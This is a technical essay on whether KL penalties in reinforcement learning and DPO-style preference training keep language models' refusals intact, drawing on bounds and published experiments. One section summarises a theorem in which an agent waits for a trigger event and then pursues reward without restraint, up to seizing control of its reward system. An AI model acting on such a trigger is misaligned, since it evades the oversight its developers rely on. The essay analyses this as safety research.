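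Skywork's team filtered out of training any group in which every response gets the same reward. When Kaddour removed such groups from the loss, the error rate rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. He suggests that on later passes through a batch, these groups steady the model by pulling it back towards the snapshot. With a fixed reference and long responses, the same pull may be what limits a model's learning.

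### The argument that reinforcement learning stays close anyway

The experiments so far rest on the assumption that the penalty is the main thing keeping a model near its starting point. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning already favours solutions close to the starting model, which would make the penalty largely redundant.

The study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three separate tasks: mathematics questions from the Open-Reasoner-Zero dataset, chemistry questions, and using software tools. For each task, it trained dozens of models with different settings, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with GRPO, using a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. It then tested the models on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task, covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding, and plotted the best trade-off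 between performance on the new task and on these benchmarks.

With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only with a large drop on the old benchmarks. The difference was greatest for mathematics, where even small gains from fine-tuning came with a sharp loss elsewhere.

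To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues used a three-layer image classifier. They pretrained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could solve the task perfectly in many different ways. The loss of accuracy on clothing closely followed the KL divergence from the starting network, measured only on the digits. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes comes from this small network. For the language models it was 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower figure to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy.

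Two further tests support the view that how far training moves a model from its starting point matters more than the training method. In the first, supervised fine-tuning on the correct digit labels closest to the starting network's own answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second, a model fine-tuned on responses from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between new and old tasks.

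They attribute the difference to the source of the training responses. Supervised fine-tuning may push the model towards answers it would almost never have written, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers. This explains well why reinforcement learning without the penalty is less destructive than one might expect. It is also a reason to limit KL, and the researchers conclude that continual learning methods should explicitly aim to minimise it.

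### Whether this holds over long reasoning runs

The result may be weaker for long reasoning runs, in which developers train for hundreds or thousands of steps and want the model to change a lot. Shenfeld and colleagues say reinforcement learning on large language models is too expensive to run easily to convergence, so they used the digit classifier to study what happens when training finishes. The classifier can show that the effect is possible, but it doesn't write thousands of tokens of reasoning or learn a new style of answering.

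Their explanation also applies most clearly to a single step. At each step the model samples from its current distribution, which may already differ somewhat from the starting model's, so small steps can add up to a large change. Mistral's team reported substantial divergence even with a penalty, and in the run that Huang and colleagues studied, the model's accuracy began to fall within 140 steps without one.

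However, Magistral, a model from the same company, improved greatly at mathematics without a penalty and kept its scores for function calling and instruction following. Both the model and its gain were much larger than in the experiments on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. This result suggests that some long runs keep general skills intact.

Shenfeld and colleagues show that unpenalised reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, while Hong and colleagues report that it forgets more than penalised reinforcement learning. These findings are compatible, but someone deciding whether to set β to 0 needs the second comparison. The plots of the best trade-offs could also understate forgetting, because a developer who chooses settings only by mathematics scores won't necessarily choose one of the models that forgot least.

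In Shenfeld and colleagues' notation, the forward KL predicts forgetting, while the usual penalty limits the reverse KL. The two are almost the same for small changes but can differ greatly for large ones, and Huang and colleagues found that raising β reduced the forward KL much less than the reverse KL. In a long training run, the penalty may therefore be least effective at limiting the forward KL, which best predicts forgetting.

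### From forgotten skills to refusals

If refusals behave like the other abilities in these experiments, we should expect a run without the penalty to lose more of them than a run with it, and to lose more as it moves further from its starting model. It should still lose fewer than supervised fine-tuning on the same task. The penalty might make little difference at the small values of β that reasoning recipes typically use, because in the experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B it only delayed the collapse.

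A model might lose refusals more easily than general skills. Mathematics training and a general knowledge test both reward working out a correct answer, so the training exercises a skill the test needs. The training doesn't exercise refusal, and it discourages refusing mathematics problems because a refusal earns the same reward as a wrong answer. This pressure may be weak, since a safety-tuned model seldom refuses a mathematics problem, and it may not carry over to requests for help with a weapon.

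Safety behaviors might also be harder to lose, because harmful requests look very different from competition problems. Updates that change how a model handles geometry might barely affect how it handles a question about poisons. We can't settle this from the relationship between KL and forgetting, because Shenfeld and colleagues fitted it to scores on ordinary benchmarks.

The choice of models limits the evidence further. In the experiments that removed the penalty, Huang and colleagues started from base models and Kaddour from random weights, so there was little or no safety tuning to lose. Hong and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which could have shown a change in refusals, but neither group tested for one.

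## What a KL limit can prove about safety

Mathematical proofs can fill part of the gap that those experiments leave. If a trained model stays within a known KL divergence of its reference, that divergence provably limits how much its unsafe rate can change. But applying the limit requires the divergence on harmful requests, which a run on mathematics problems never computes. The limit is also useful only when that divergence is small, and over a long reasoning response it often isn't.

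### The best model under a penalty

Suppose training maximised the penalised objective exactly. Ziegler and colleagues showed that the result would be the reference distribution with each response reweighted by e^(r/β), and Dymetman gives a short proof. Take one prompt. Let p(y) be the reference model's probability for response y, r(y) the reward, and q any distribution that the trained model might have. The candidate for the best distribution is

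$$q^*(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives ln q* = ln p + r/β − ln Z. Substituting this into the definition of KL(q‖q*), multiplying by β and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

The left side is the penalised objective. On the right, β ln Z is the same for every q, and KL(q‖q*) is zero when q equals q* and positive otherwise. So q* is the unique best distribution.

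Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.001. The formula multiplies the probability of every right answer by e^1000 before rescaling, so the chance of a wrong answer falls to about 10^−433. The right answers keep the same odds relative to each other, and each becomes ten times as probable as before. For practical purposes, the result is the reference model conditioned on being correct, which is the distribution you would get by sampling from the reference model and discarding wrong answers.

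The reverse KL of this distribution from the reference is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Multiplied by β, that is a penalty of 0.0023, which barely affects the outcome because the gain in reward is 0.9. Dymetman calculates that β would have to be 0.23 before the best model for this question was right only 90% of the time. At the 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used, the best model would be wrong about once in eight billion attempts.

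However, a small β does separate equally accurate models. For example, the conditioned reference is always correct, and so is a model that always gives one particular right answer. If the reference gives that answer once in a million attempts, the second model has a divergence of 13.8 nats. With β = 0.001, the objective is 0.998 for the conditioned reference and 0.986 for the repetitive model, while with β = 0 it is 1 for both. The repetitive model would score higher if the conditioned reference were wrong only a little over 1% of the time.

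Perfect accuracy on that question requires a KL divergence of at least 2.3 nats, but training does not reach that minimum. Changing the weights also alters the probabilities of thousands of tokens that don't affect whether the answer is right, and over a long response those differences can add up to a penalty as large as the reward. That would explain why, in the Skywork experiment, β = 0.001 pulled the model back towards its starting point and stopped it improving.

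A network may also be unable to represent the best distribution. Dymetman illustrates this with strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, where a string is valid if its first and last symbols match. The base model produces a valid string about 35% of the time. The model being trained sees only the previous symbol when it chooses the next, so it has no access to the first symbol when it chooses the third. With β = 0.2, the best such model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β = 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone, although six other valid strings account for about half of the conditioned base model's probability. Other models with the same limit stay much closer to the conditioned base model, but they score worse because they produce fewer valid strings.

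Large language models are far more flexible than this one, and Dymetman predicts the collapse in them only qualitatively, without proving it. The prediction still weakens the argument for safety, because equally rewarded responses are guaranteed to keep their original odds relative to one another only if training reaches the exact optimum.

### From a divergence to an unsafe rate

Pinsker's inequality gives a bound that holds whether or not training reached an optimum. If the KL divergence between two distributions is at most κ nats, the probability of any event differs between them by at most √(κ/2). One such event is the judge labeling a response as harmful help, so the unsafe rate on a given prompt can change by at most √(κ/2).

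*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) extends this bound from one prompt to a set of prompts. The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to each prompt, then uses the fact that an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. The unsafe rate over the set therefore changes by at most √(κ/2), where κ is now the average divergence over that set.

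A KL limit of 0.02 nats per response bounds the change in a rate at 10 percentage points, and a limit of 0.5 nats bounds it at 50. At 2 nats or more, the bound gives no information, because a rate can't change by more than 100 points.

Pinsker's bound is loose when the starting rate is near 0 or 1, as it should be for the unsafe rate of a safety-tuned model. A sharper limit comes from the data processing inequality, which *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses to study success rates in mathematics. Sorting responses into two groups, such as harmful and harmless, can lower the KL divergence between two models but never raise it. So if the unsafe rate goes from a to b, the full divergence must be at least

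$$b\ln\frac{b}{a}+(1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a}$$

The same formula applies to the rate of correct answers. Solving it for b gives the furthest that each rate could rise under a given limit on reverse KL:

| Limit on reverse KL, per response | Pinsker's bound on any change | Highest unsafe rate, starting from 1% | Highest success rate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 10 points | 3.6% | 16.5% |
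| 0.5 nats | 50 points | 22% | 50% |
| 2 nats | no limit | 58% | 95% |

The last two columns show why such a limit is hard to rely on. At 0.02 nats, the guarantee on unsafe responses is strong, but a model under the same limit on mathematics could hardly learn anything. At 2 nats, the model could learn almost everything about the question, but an unsafe rate of 1% could rise to 58%. A guarantee has to cover this worst case, even though there is no particular reason for a model that moves 2 nats while improving at algebra to become harmful.

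The limit also restricts how much safer a model can become. If the reference helps with half of a set of harmful requests, a model within 0.02 nats of it must still help with at least about 40% of them. Latif and colleagues make the same point about a similar bound on how far the weights move. They describe it as a statement about staying close to the starting model, not a safety certificate.

These bounds use the KL divergence of a whole response, but GRPO's loss averages the KL term over tokens, so trainers log it in nats per token. In one GRPO run with β = 0.04, Latif and colleagues logged a mean of less than about 0.0019 nats per token. The responses averaged roughly 750 to 790 tokens, so the total could be as much as 1.5 nats per response, which gives a Pinsker bound of 87 percentage points. For a 10,000-token reasoning response, 0.0002 nats per token is enough to raise the bound to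 100 points, where it rules nothing out. The logged figure is only a rough guide, because the trainer sampled responses at a reduced temperature, which favours likely tokens, but computed the probabilities without that adjustment.

GRPO changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty by dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation. When one answer in ten is right, that deviation is 0.3, so dividing by it makes the reward signal about 3.3 times as strong. A β of 0.001 in the GRPO loss then corresponds to about 0.0003 in the objective above, and the penalty is even less of an obstacle to a model that can find the shortcut to the right answer. Averaging over tokens does not by itself weaken the penalty, since GRPO averages the reward signal over the same tokens.

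### When success and safety are independent

The bounds above allow for any change of a given size, including one aimed entirely at producing harmful responses. Reinforcement learning on mathematics doesn't aim to produce harmful responses, so a theorem that took the reward into account might prove more. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) attempt such a theorem in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They treat each response as following one of a finite number of "token paths", or patterns of response. On a given prompt, each path has fixed probabilities of succeeding, g, and of being safe, s.

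The best model under the penalty reweights each path by w = e^(g/β). Its average safety is therefore the reference model's average of s × w, divided by the reference model's average of w. Subtracting the reference model's own average safety leaves

$$\text{change in safety}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}$$

The covariance measures whether paths that succeed more often tend to be safer. If success and safety are statistically independent across the reference model's paths, the covariance is zero and the best model is exactly as safe as the reference. This is true for any β above zero, however much accuracy improves.

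For prompts where independence fails, Cho and colleagues prove that the change in safety is at most √χ². The χ² divergence is the reference model's average of (ρ − 1)², where ρ is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. In the example with 10% correct answers, ρ is 10 for correct responses and 0 for the rest, so χ² = 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9 and the bound is 3. Safety is a rate between 0 and 1, so a bound of 3 rules nothing out. At small β the bound is close to √(1/a − 1), where a is the reference model's success rate, so it falls below 1 only on questions that the reference model answers correctly more than half the time. Cho and colleagues trained with β between 0.0001 and 0.001, which is well within the small-β range.

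The guarantee is empty partly because of how it is proved. In the example, no response becomes more than ten times as probable, so if the reference model gives unsafe responses 1% of the time, the optimal model gives them at most 10% of the time. But that argument works only for the exact optimum, and it gives a weaker limit on harder questions. If the reference model is right once in a hundred attempts, the rate of unsafe responses could rise from 1% to 100%.

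The useful part of the theory depends on independence. Cho and colleagues argue that well-designed rewards achieve it, such as a reward of zero outside the target task, but whether a reward does so depends on the prompt.

On an ordinary mathematics problem, nearly every response is safe, whether it is right or wrong, so the assumption that safety is independent of correctness holds. But this only shows that the model stays safe on ordinary mathematics problems, where its safety was not in doubt.

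On a harmful request with no checkable answer, such as a request for instructions to hurt someone, every response earns zero reward. Success never varies, so the assumption holds again, and the best model answers exactly as the reference did. A developer would want this result, but it follows only if the request was among the training prompts, because the objective covers no others.

The assumption fails when a harmful response can pass the check. Suppose a coding dataset includes a request for a program that breaks into other people's computers, and tests that the program must pass. The reference model refuses 90% of the time and writes a working program 10% of the time. Refusing gets a reward of 0 and the working program gets 1. With β = 0.001, the best model always writes the program. The unsafe rate rises from 10% to 100%, while the divergence is still 2.3 nats and the penalty is still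 0.0023, as before. Few training sets are likely to contain many requests like this. A milder case is more plausible: a legitimate question about chemistry or security looks dangerous, and the model sometimes refuses it. A refusal gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so training removes it.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by following the training process rather than its end point. It models GRPO as a flow of probability between good and bad responses, with a checker that makes mistakes. The outcome depends on how often the checker passes good responses minus how often it passes bad ones. With a KL penalty, training settles at a stable mix of good and bad responses. If the checker passes both equally often, the share of bad responses stays at the reference model's level. If it passes bad responses more often, their share settles above that level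 and approaches 100% as β shrinks.

Rad and colleagues analyse right and wrong answers, but the algebra would be the same for refusals and harmful help. It suggests that a KL penalty can keep refusals steady where the reward is the same for both, and that a small penalty gives little protection where the reward is higher for harmful help. By their formula, if the reward's push towards bad responses is a thousand times β, good responses keep a share of about 0.7%. They advise using the penalty for stability, not as a substitute for an accurate reward. Their training experiments all used β = 0, so the predictions about the penalty are untested.

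Cho and colleagues also measured harmful responses before and after training and found almost no change. That finding could hold even if the theorem's assumptions are false.

### What a penalty on mathematics leaves open

A deeper problem is that Cho and colleagues' proof finds the best distribution for each prompt separately, which is valid if the model can respond to every prompt independently. A neural network can't, because the same weights produce its answers to geometry questions and to requests for weapons. Training on geometry might make some general pattern more common, such as working out what the user wants and carrying it through to the end. On a harmful request, that pattern is less safe than refusing in the first sentence. The proof's independence assumption concerns success and safety on the same prompt, so it doesn't address how training on one prompt affects responses to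 another.

Two models that answer every mathematics question in the training set identically get the same penalised score, even if one refuses all harmful requests and the other refuses none. Pinsker's inequality doesn't rule out this difference, because a small divergence on one set of prompts provides a bound for that set only. *MMLA* (2026) gives the same warning about a bound that sums the divergence of many successive updates.

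The clearest example comes from a run whose training and test prompts were much more alike. Latif and colleagues were trying to make VibeThinker, a 3B reasoning model, refuse harmful requests again. They trained it with GRPO on harmful and harmless requests, under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that told it to refuse the harmful ones. The KL penalty compared the model with its starting checkpoint under that same system prompt. They then tested the model without the system prompt, because people who download an open model may not add one.

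They point out that the penalty gives no bound on the unsafe rate in that test, because it limits the divergence when the system prompt is present, while the bound requires the divergence when it is absent. If removing one instruction invalidates the guarantee, then so does changing from mathematics problems to requests for help with a weapon.

Latif and colleagues also describe how a model can change a great deal elsewhere while its divergence on the training prompts stays low. For a small change in the weights, u, the average divergence on the training prompts is approximately

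$$\tfrac12\,u^{\top}F\,u$$

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's responses to the training prompts are to each direction of change in its weights. If a change in some direction hardly affects those responses, the weights can move far in that direction with almost no increase in KL.

A direction that had no effect on mathematics would be harmless, because the mathematics reward wouldn't push the model along it. The worrying directions are those with a large effect on refusals and at least a small effect on mathematics. In an invented example, one step in such a direction raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 52.5% and lowers the chance of refusing a harmful request from 99% to 50%. The divergence on the mathematics question is about 0.001 nats. With β = 0.04, the penalty is only 0.00005, while the reward rises by 0.025, so training takes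 the step. The divergence on the harmful request is 1.6 nats, but the run never computes it.

We don't know how common such directions are in real models. There is some reason to suspect they exist, since earlier research cited by Latif and colleagues links refusal to a low-dimensional direction in a model's internal activations. A behaviour that depends on so little of the network might be easy to disturb by accident. However, Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting correlates with divergence on the new task. This suggests that staying close to the original model on mathematics helps to preserve other abilities, though a correlation can't guarantee this.

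One response is to limit the change in the weights, a limit that doesn't depend on any choice of prompts. It treats all directions equally, so it also restricts movement in directions that barely change the KL. Latif and colleagues show that such a limit bounds the change in the unsafe rate if that rate varies smoothly with the weights. The bound includes a constant for how steeply the rate varies, which they did not estimate and warn can be large. They also propose testing whether limiting the weight change preserves the refusal direction, but did not run the test.

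The more direct response is to compute the divergence on harmful requests. If a trainer mixed these requests into a mathematics run and gave every response to them the same reward, only the KL term would affect training on them. On those prompts, the optimum would be to respond as the reference model does. Filtering out groups of responses with identical rewards, as Skywork's team did to help its model learn, would remove this protection. The protection also requires β above zero, so adding these prompts would not help in a recipe without a KL penalty.

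### A reference that only imitates safe behaviour

Even a small KL divergence on the right prompts guarantees only that the model resembles its reference, which itself only approximates what its developers wanted. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the reference has learned to imitate people the developers trust.

KL divergences don't chain together, so a model can be close to a reference that is close to trusted people and still be far from those people. Suppose the trusted people would never help with a certain request, and the reference model, which learned from them, helps 1% of the time. The divergence of the people from the reference is only 0.01 nats, which makes the reference a good imitation. A trained model identical to the reference has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the people is infinite because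 it sometimes does what they never do. A good imitator can't avoid this, since it has limited data and must leave some probability for things it hasn't seen. Reinforcement learning can then increase that probability, and the table above shows how far 1% can grow.

Their main theorem concerns situations unlike anything in the training data. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the people's behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. One possible explanation is that they behave normally until some event happens, and from then on do whatever maximises the reward. Before the event, this fits the data as well as the explanation that they always behave normally, so the imitator can't rule it out. The imitator gives it only a little less weight than the simpler explanation, depending on how many extra bits of program are needed to describe the event and the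 reward.

An agent can exploit this by waiting for the event and then pursuing the reward without restraint. However long it acts, its total divergence from the imitator is at most roughly that number of extra bits. Collecting more data barely helps. Some simple events that had never happened before will occur in the new data, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

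This matters most when the highest reward requires something dangerous, such as an agent taking control of the system that rewards it. A model learning algebra from an answer checker is a much milder case. Also, no real language model is an ideal imitator, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as they describe it. When they fine-tuned a language model under a KL penalty towards Mixtral 8x7B, a base model from Mistral, the fine-tuned model exploited the base model's tendency to leave some probability on simple behaviour, with results that they call bad but not catastrophic. They propose using a reference model that asks for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading its probability over things that the trusted people might do. They prove that this would avoid the problem in theory, but the ideal version requires too much computation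 to run, and they could not test it.

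## How DPO is tied to its reference model and its data

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without reinforcement learning. Some developers use both DPO and reinforcement learning, as the Allen Institute for AI did for OLMo 3. Unlike reinforcement learning at β = 0, DPO always includes a reference model in its loss, but this doesn't necessarily make it safer for refusals. The loss compares the model with its reference only on a fixed list of responses, and does so in a way that can let refusals disappear.

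### From the penalised objective to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted the result of RLHF without its reward model or its sampling. Their data consists of prompts, each with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. They use the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which every response has a hidden reward r, and the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference in rewards:

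$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%.

DPO skips the reward model and works backwards from the best distribution under the penalised objective, π*, which is the reference reweighted by e^(r/β) and divided by the constant Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$$

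Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it exactly. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and subtracting one reward from the other cancels it. The Bradley–Terry formula then contains only the probabilities that the two models give to the two responses. The last step is to replace π* with the model being trained, π_θ, and choose the weights that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss:

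$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big],\qquad \Delta=\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

The gap Δ is how much, in nats, the model has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, compared with the reference model.

Training with this loss requires no sampling, because both responses are already in the dataset and the model only has to compute their probabilities. The reference model contributes one fixed number per pair, which *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes as a constant offset. A trainer can compute these offsets once, before training, and then remove the reference model from memory.

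A KL penalty in reinforcement learning averages over the responses that the current model would give, so the trainer has to keep generating them. DPO's derivation solves for the effect of the penalty in advance, which removes that average. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicitly integrated through the reference model. That description is correct at the exact optimum, but a training run may stop far from it.

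### A push that fades and never reverses

Each pair pushes the model to raise the log-probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one. The strength of the push is β times a factor, σ(−βΔ), where Δ is how much the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one have risen from the reference model. Training usually starts with the model equal to the reference, so Δ is 0 and the factor is 0.5. With β = 0.1, the factor falls to 0.1 when Δ is about 22 nats, where the odds are 3.5 billion times those in the reference model. With β = 1, it falls to 0.1 at 2.2 nats, where the odds are only nine times those in the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor can make a model degenerate.

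A large β makes a strong preference in the reference hard to overturn. If the reference makes a harmful answer 1,000 times as likely as a refusal and the dataset prefers the refusal, the model must shift their log-ratio by 6.9 nats to make them equally likely. At that point, the factor that scales the DPO gradient is still 0.33 with β = 0.1, but only 0.001 with β = 1. The same resistance would help preserve a safety-tuned reference's refusals if some pairs in the dataset favoured the harmful answer.

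However, the push only weakens and never reverses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the slope of the DPO loss is negative at every value of the gap, so training on a pair keeps pushing the two responses apart no matter how far apart they already are. A KL penalty, by contrast, pulls the model back once moving further adds more to the penalty than to the reward.

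If raters agree on every pair, the loss has no minimum at any finite gap and approaches zero as the gap grows. This is because the Bradley–Terry model can fit a unanimous preference only with an infinite difference in reward, which makes the optimal gap infinite for any finite β. Disagreement among raters gives the loss a minimum. If 90% of labels favour one response and 10% favour the other, and β = 0.1, the minimum is at a gap of 22 nats. Widening the gap further raises the loss on the minority's labels by more than it lowers the loss on the majority's.

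Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, expect DPO to behave reasonably well in practice because human preferences are almost never unanimous. This reason applies less to reasoning data, because a correct answer always beats a wrong one when a program labels the pairs. Preferences between refusals and harmful answers are nearly as one-sided.

Azar and colleagues proposed a reply to this problem, called identity preference optimization (IPO). It replaces DPO's loss with a squared one:

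$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

For a pair with a unanimous preference, this loss is lowest at a gap of 1/(2β), which is 5 nats when β = 0.1. If the gap grows larger, training on the pair moves the model back towards the reference.

Tang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from Azar and colleagues, in which the reference gives three possible answers equal probability and the data always ranks the first above the second and the second above the third. DPO keeps raising the probability of the first answer despite the reference. Solving the example for the loss above shows that IPO stops at probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% with β = 1, and at 96%, 3% and 0.1% with β = 0.1, so a low β still allows the model to become nearly certain of the first answer.

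IPO's fixed target can also leave the model favouring the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens even when the model fits the IPO loss perfectly, if the reference favours the rejected response by more than the target gap. In the earlier example, the reference favoured the harmful answer by 6.9 nats. With β = 0.1 the target gap is 5 nats, so a model that fits the loss perfectly would still be more likely to give the harmful answer than the refusal.

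### What happens to responses outside the dataset

DPO and IPO both compare the two responses in a preference pair, so neither determines the pair's total probability. For example, if a harmful request has three possible responses and the dataset contains only one pair, with refusal A preferred to refusal B, neither loss determines the probability of the third response.

| | Refusal A | Refusal B | Harmful help | Gap Δ | Reverse KL from reference |
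|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome 1 | 79.2% | 0.8% | 20% | 4.6 nats | 0.5 nats |
| Outcome 2 | 4% | 0.04% | 96% | 4.6 nats | 1.4 nats |

Both outcomes make refusal A about 100 times as likely as refusal B, so they have the same DPO loss and the same IPO loss. In the second outcome, both refusals have lost probability and the model nearly always gives harmful help. A true KL penalty would favour the first outcome, because the penalty depends on the probabilities of all three responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses a similar three-response case to prove that a model can minimise IPO's loss and still be arbitrarily bad if the reference does not cover one of the responses.

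Several groups had noticed that the probability of the preferred response often falls during DPO. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement and investigated which responses gain probability instead. The displacement is benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they mean something quite different.

In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on one-token answers to a single prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. IPO gave similar results in the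 single-token experiments, as expected, because its loss also depends only on the gap.

This happens because a model scores each candidate token by comparing its internal state with a vector that represents the token, and DPO moves that state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction may point towards tokens with another meaning. For example, "No" and "Never" both express negation, so the direction between them may have little to do with negation.

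### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then tested whether the same thing could happen to refusals. They used two models that already refused most harmful requests, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it was marked as preferred in the training pair. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better response.

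Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so DPO mostly trained them to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Refusal was the only goal of training, so a reward for helpfulness can't explain the drop.

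This is strong evidence against relying on a reference model in the loss to protect refusals, because the reference had already learned to refuse, the training prompts were harmful requests, and the labels favoured refusing. A mathematics run would have none of those labels and few of those prompts. However, the result depends on an unfavourable dataset. When the researchers trained on human-labelled SORRY-Bench responses from a varied set of models, the preferred responses gained probability and the refusal rate did not fall.

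To fix this, they remove the pairs that cause the most displacement. They score each pair by how similar its two responses are inside the model. To compute the score, which they call centered hidden embedding similarity, they sum the model's internal states over the tokens of each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. On general preference data, higher scores went with larger falls in the preferred response's probability, while two simpler measures of similarity did not predict the fall.

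Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but beyond that refusals fell again. Pairs in which both responses refused, or neither did, tended to have the highest scores, and training on either kind alone reduced refusals. Adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response also prevented the fall, though it increased refusals less than filtering did.

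These models are small, and Razin and colleagues note that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well. But the damage occurred because most pairs contained two responses of the same type, and this is likely whenever a developer gives an already safe model more safety training using its own responses.

### How DPO's distance differs from KL

Tang and colleagues explain mathematically how DPO's comparison with its reference differs from a KL penalty. For small gaps, the DPO loss for one pair is approximately

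$$\ln 2-\frac{\beta\Delta}{2}+\frac{\beta^2\Delta^2}{8}$$

The second term favours a larger gap, and the third discourages moving away from the reference in either direction. Tang and colleagues show that reducing the KL divergence also amounts to reducing a squared term of this kind. The KL version averages over responses from the current model, while DPO's averages over responses in the dataset. The two are similar when the model is close to the reference and the dataset's responses resemble the model's own. In the second outcome in the table, 96% of the model's responses are harmful, and the dataset contains none of those harmful responses.

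They tracked both quantities while training models to summarise text at many values of β. At high β, the KL divergence and the squared term rose together. At low β, the model moved far from the reference and the connection weakened. Even in the range where the two agreed best, the KL divergence rose from about 0.3 to 32 while the squared term rose from about 0.03 to 3, so a small change in the squared term, which DPO limits, can accompany a much larger change in KL.

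β still controls how far the model moves, though only loosely. In a test where an 11-billion-weight model acted as the judge, a DPO run with β = 0.01 moved far from the reference and quality suffered. β = 100 held the model too close, and values around 1 worked best overall. IPO and the other losses they tried reached about the same peak quality at about the same KL divergence, once each had a suitable β.

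### Updating the reference in offline training

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO's shrinking gradient can make displacement hard to reverse. Once the gap between the preferred and rejected responses is large, the loss is nearly flat, so it does little to restore any probability the preferred response has lost.

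Trust region DPO (TR-DPO) updates the reference during training. A hard update copies the current model into the reference every τ steps, which resets every pair's gap to zero and its factor to 0.5. With β = 0.1, ten such updates would let a pair's total gap from the original model reach about 220 nats without the factor ever falling below 0.1. A soft update moves the reference's weights a fraction α of the way towards the model's at every step.

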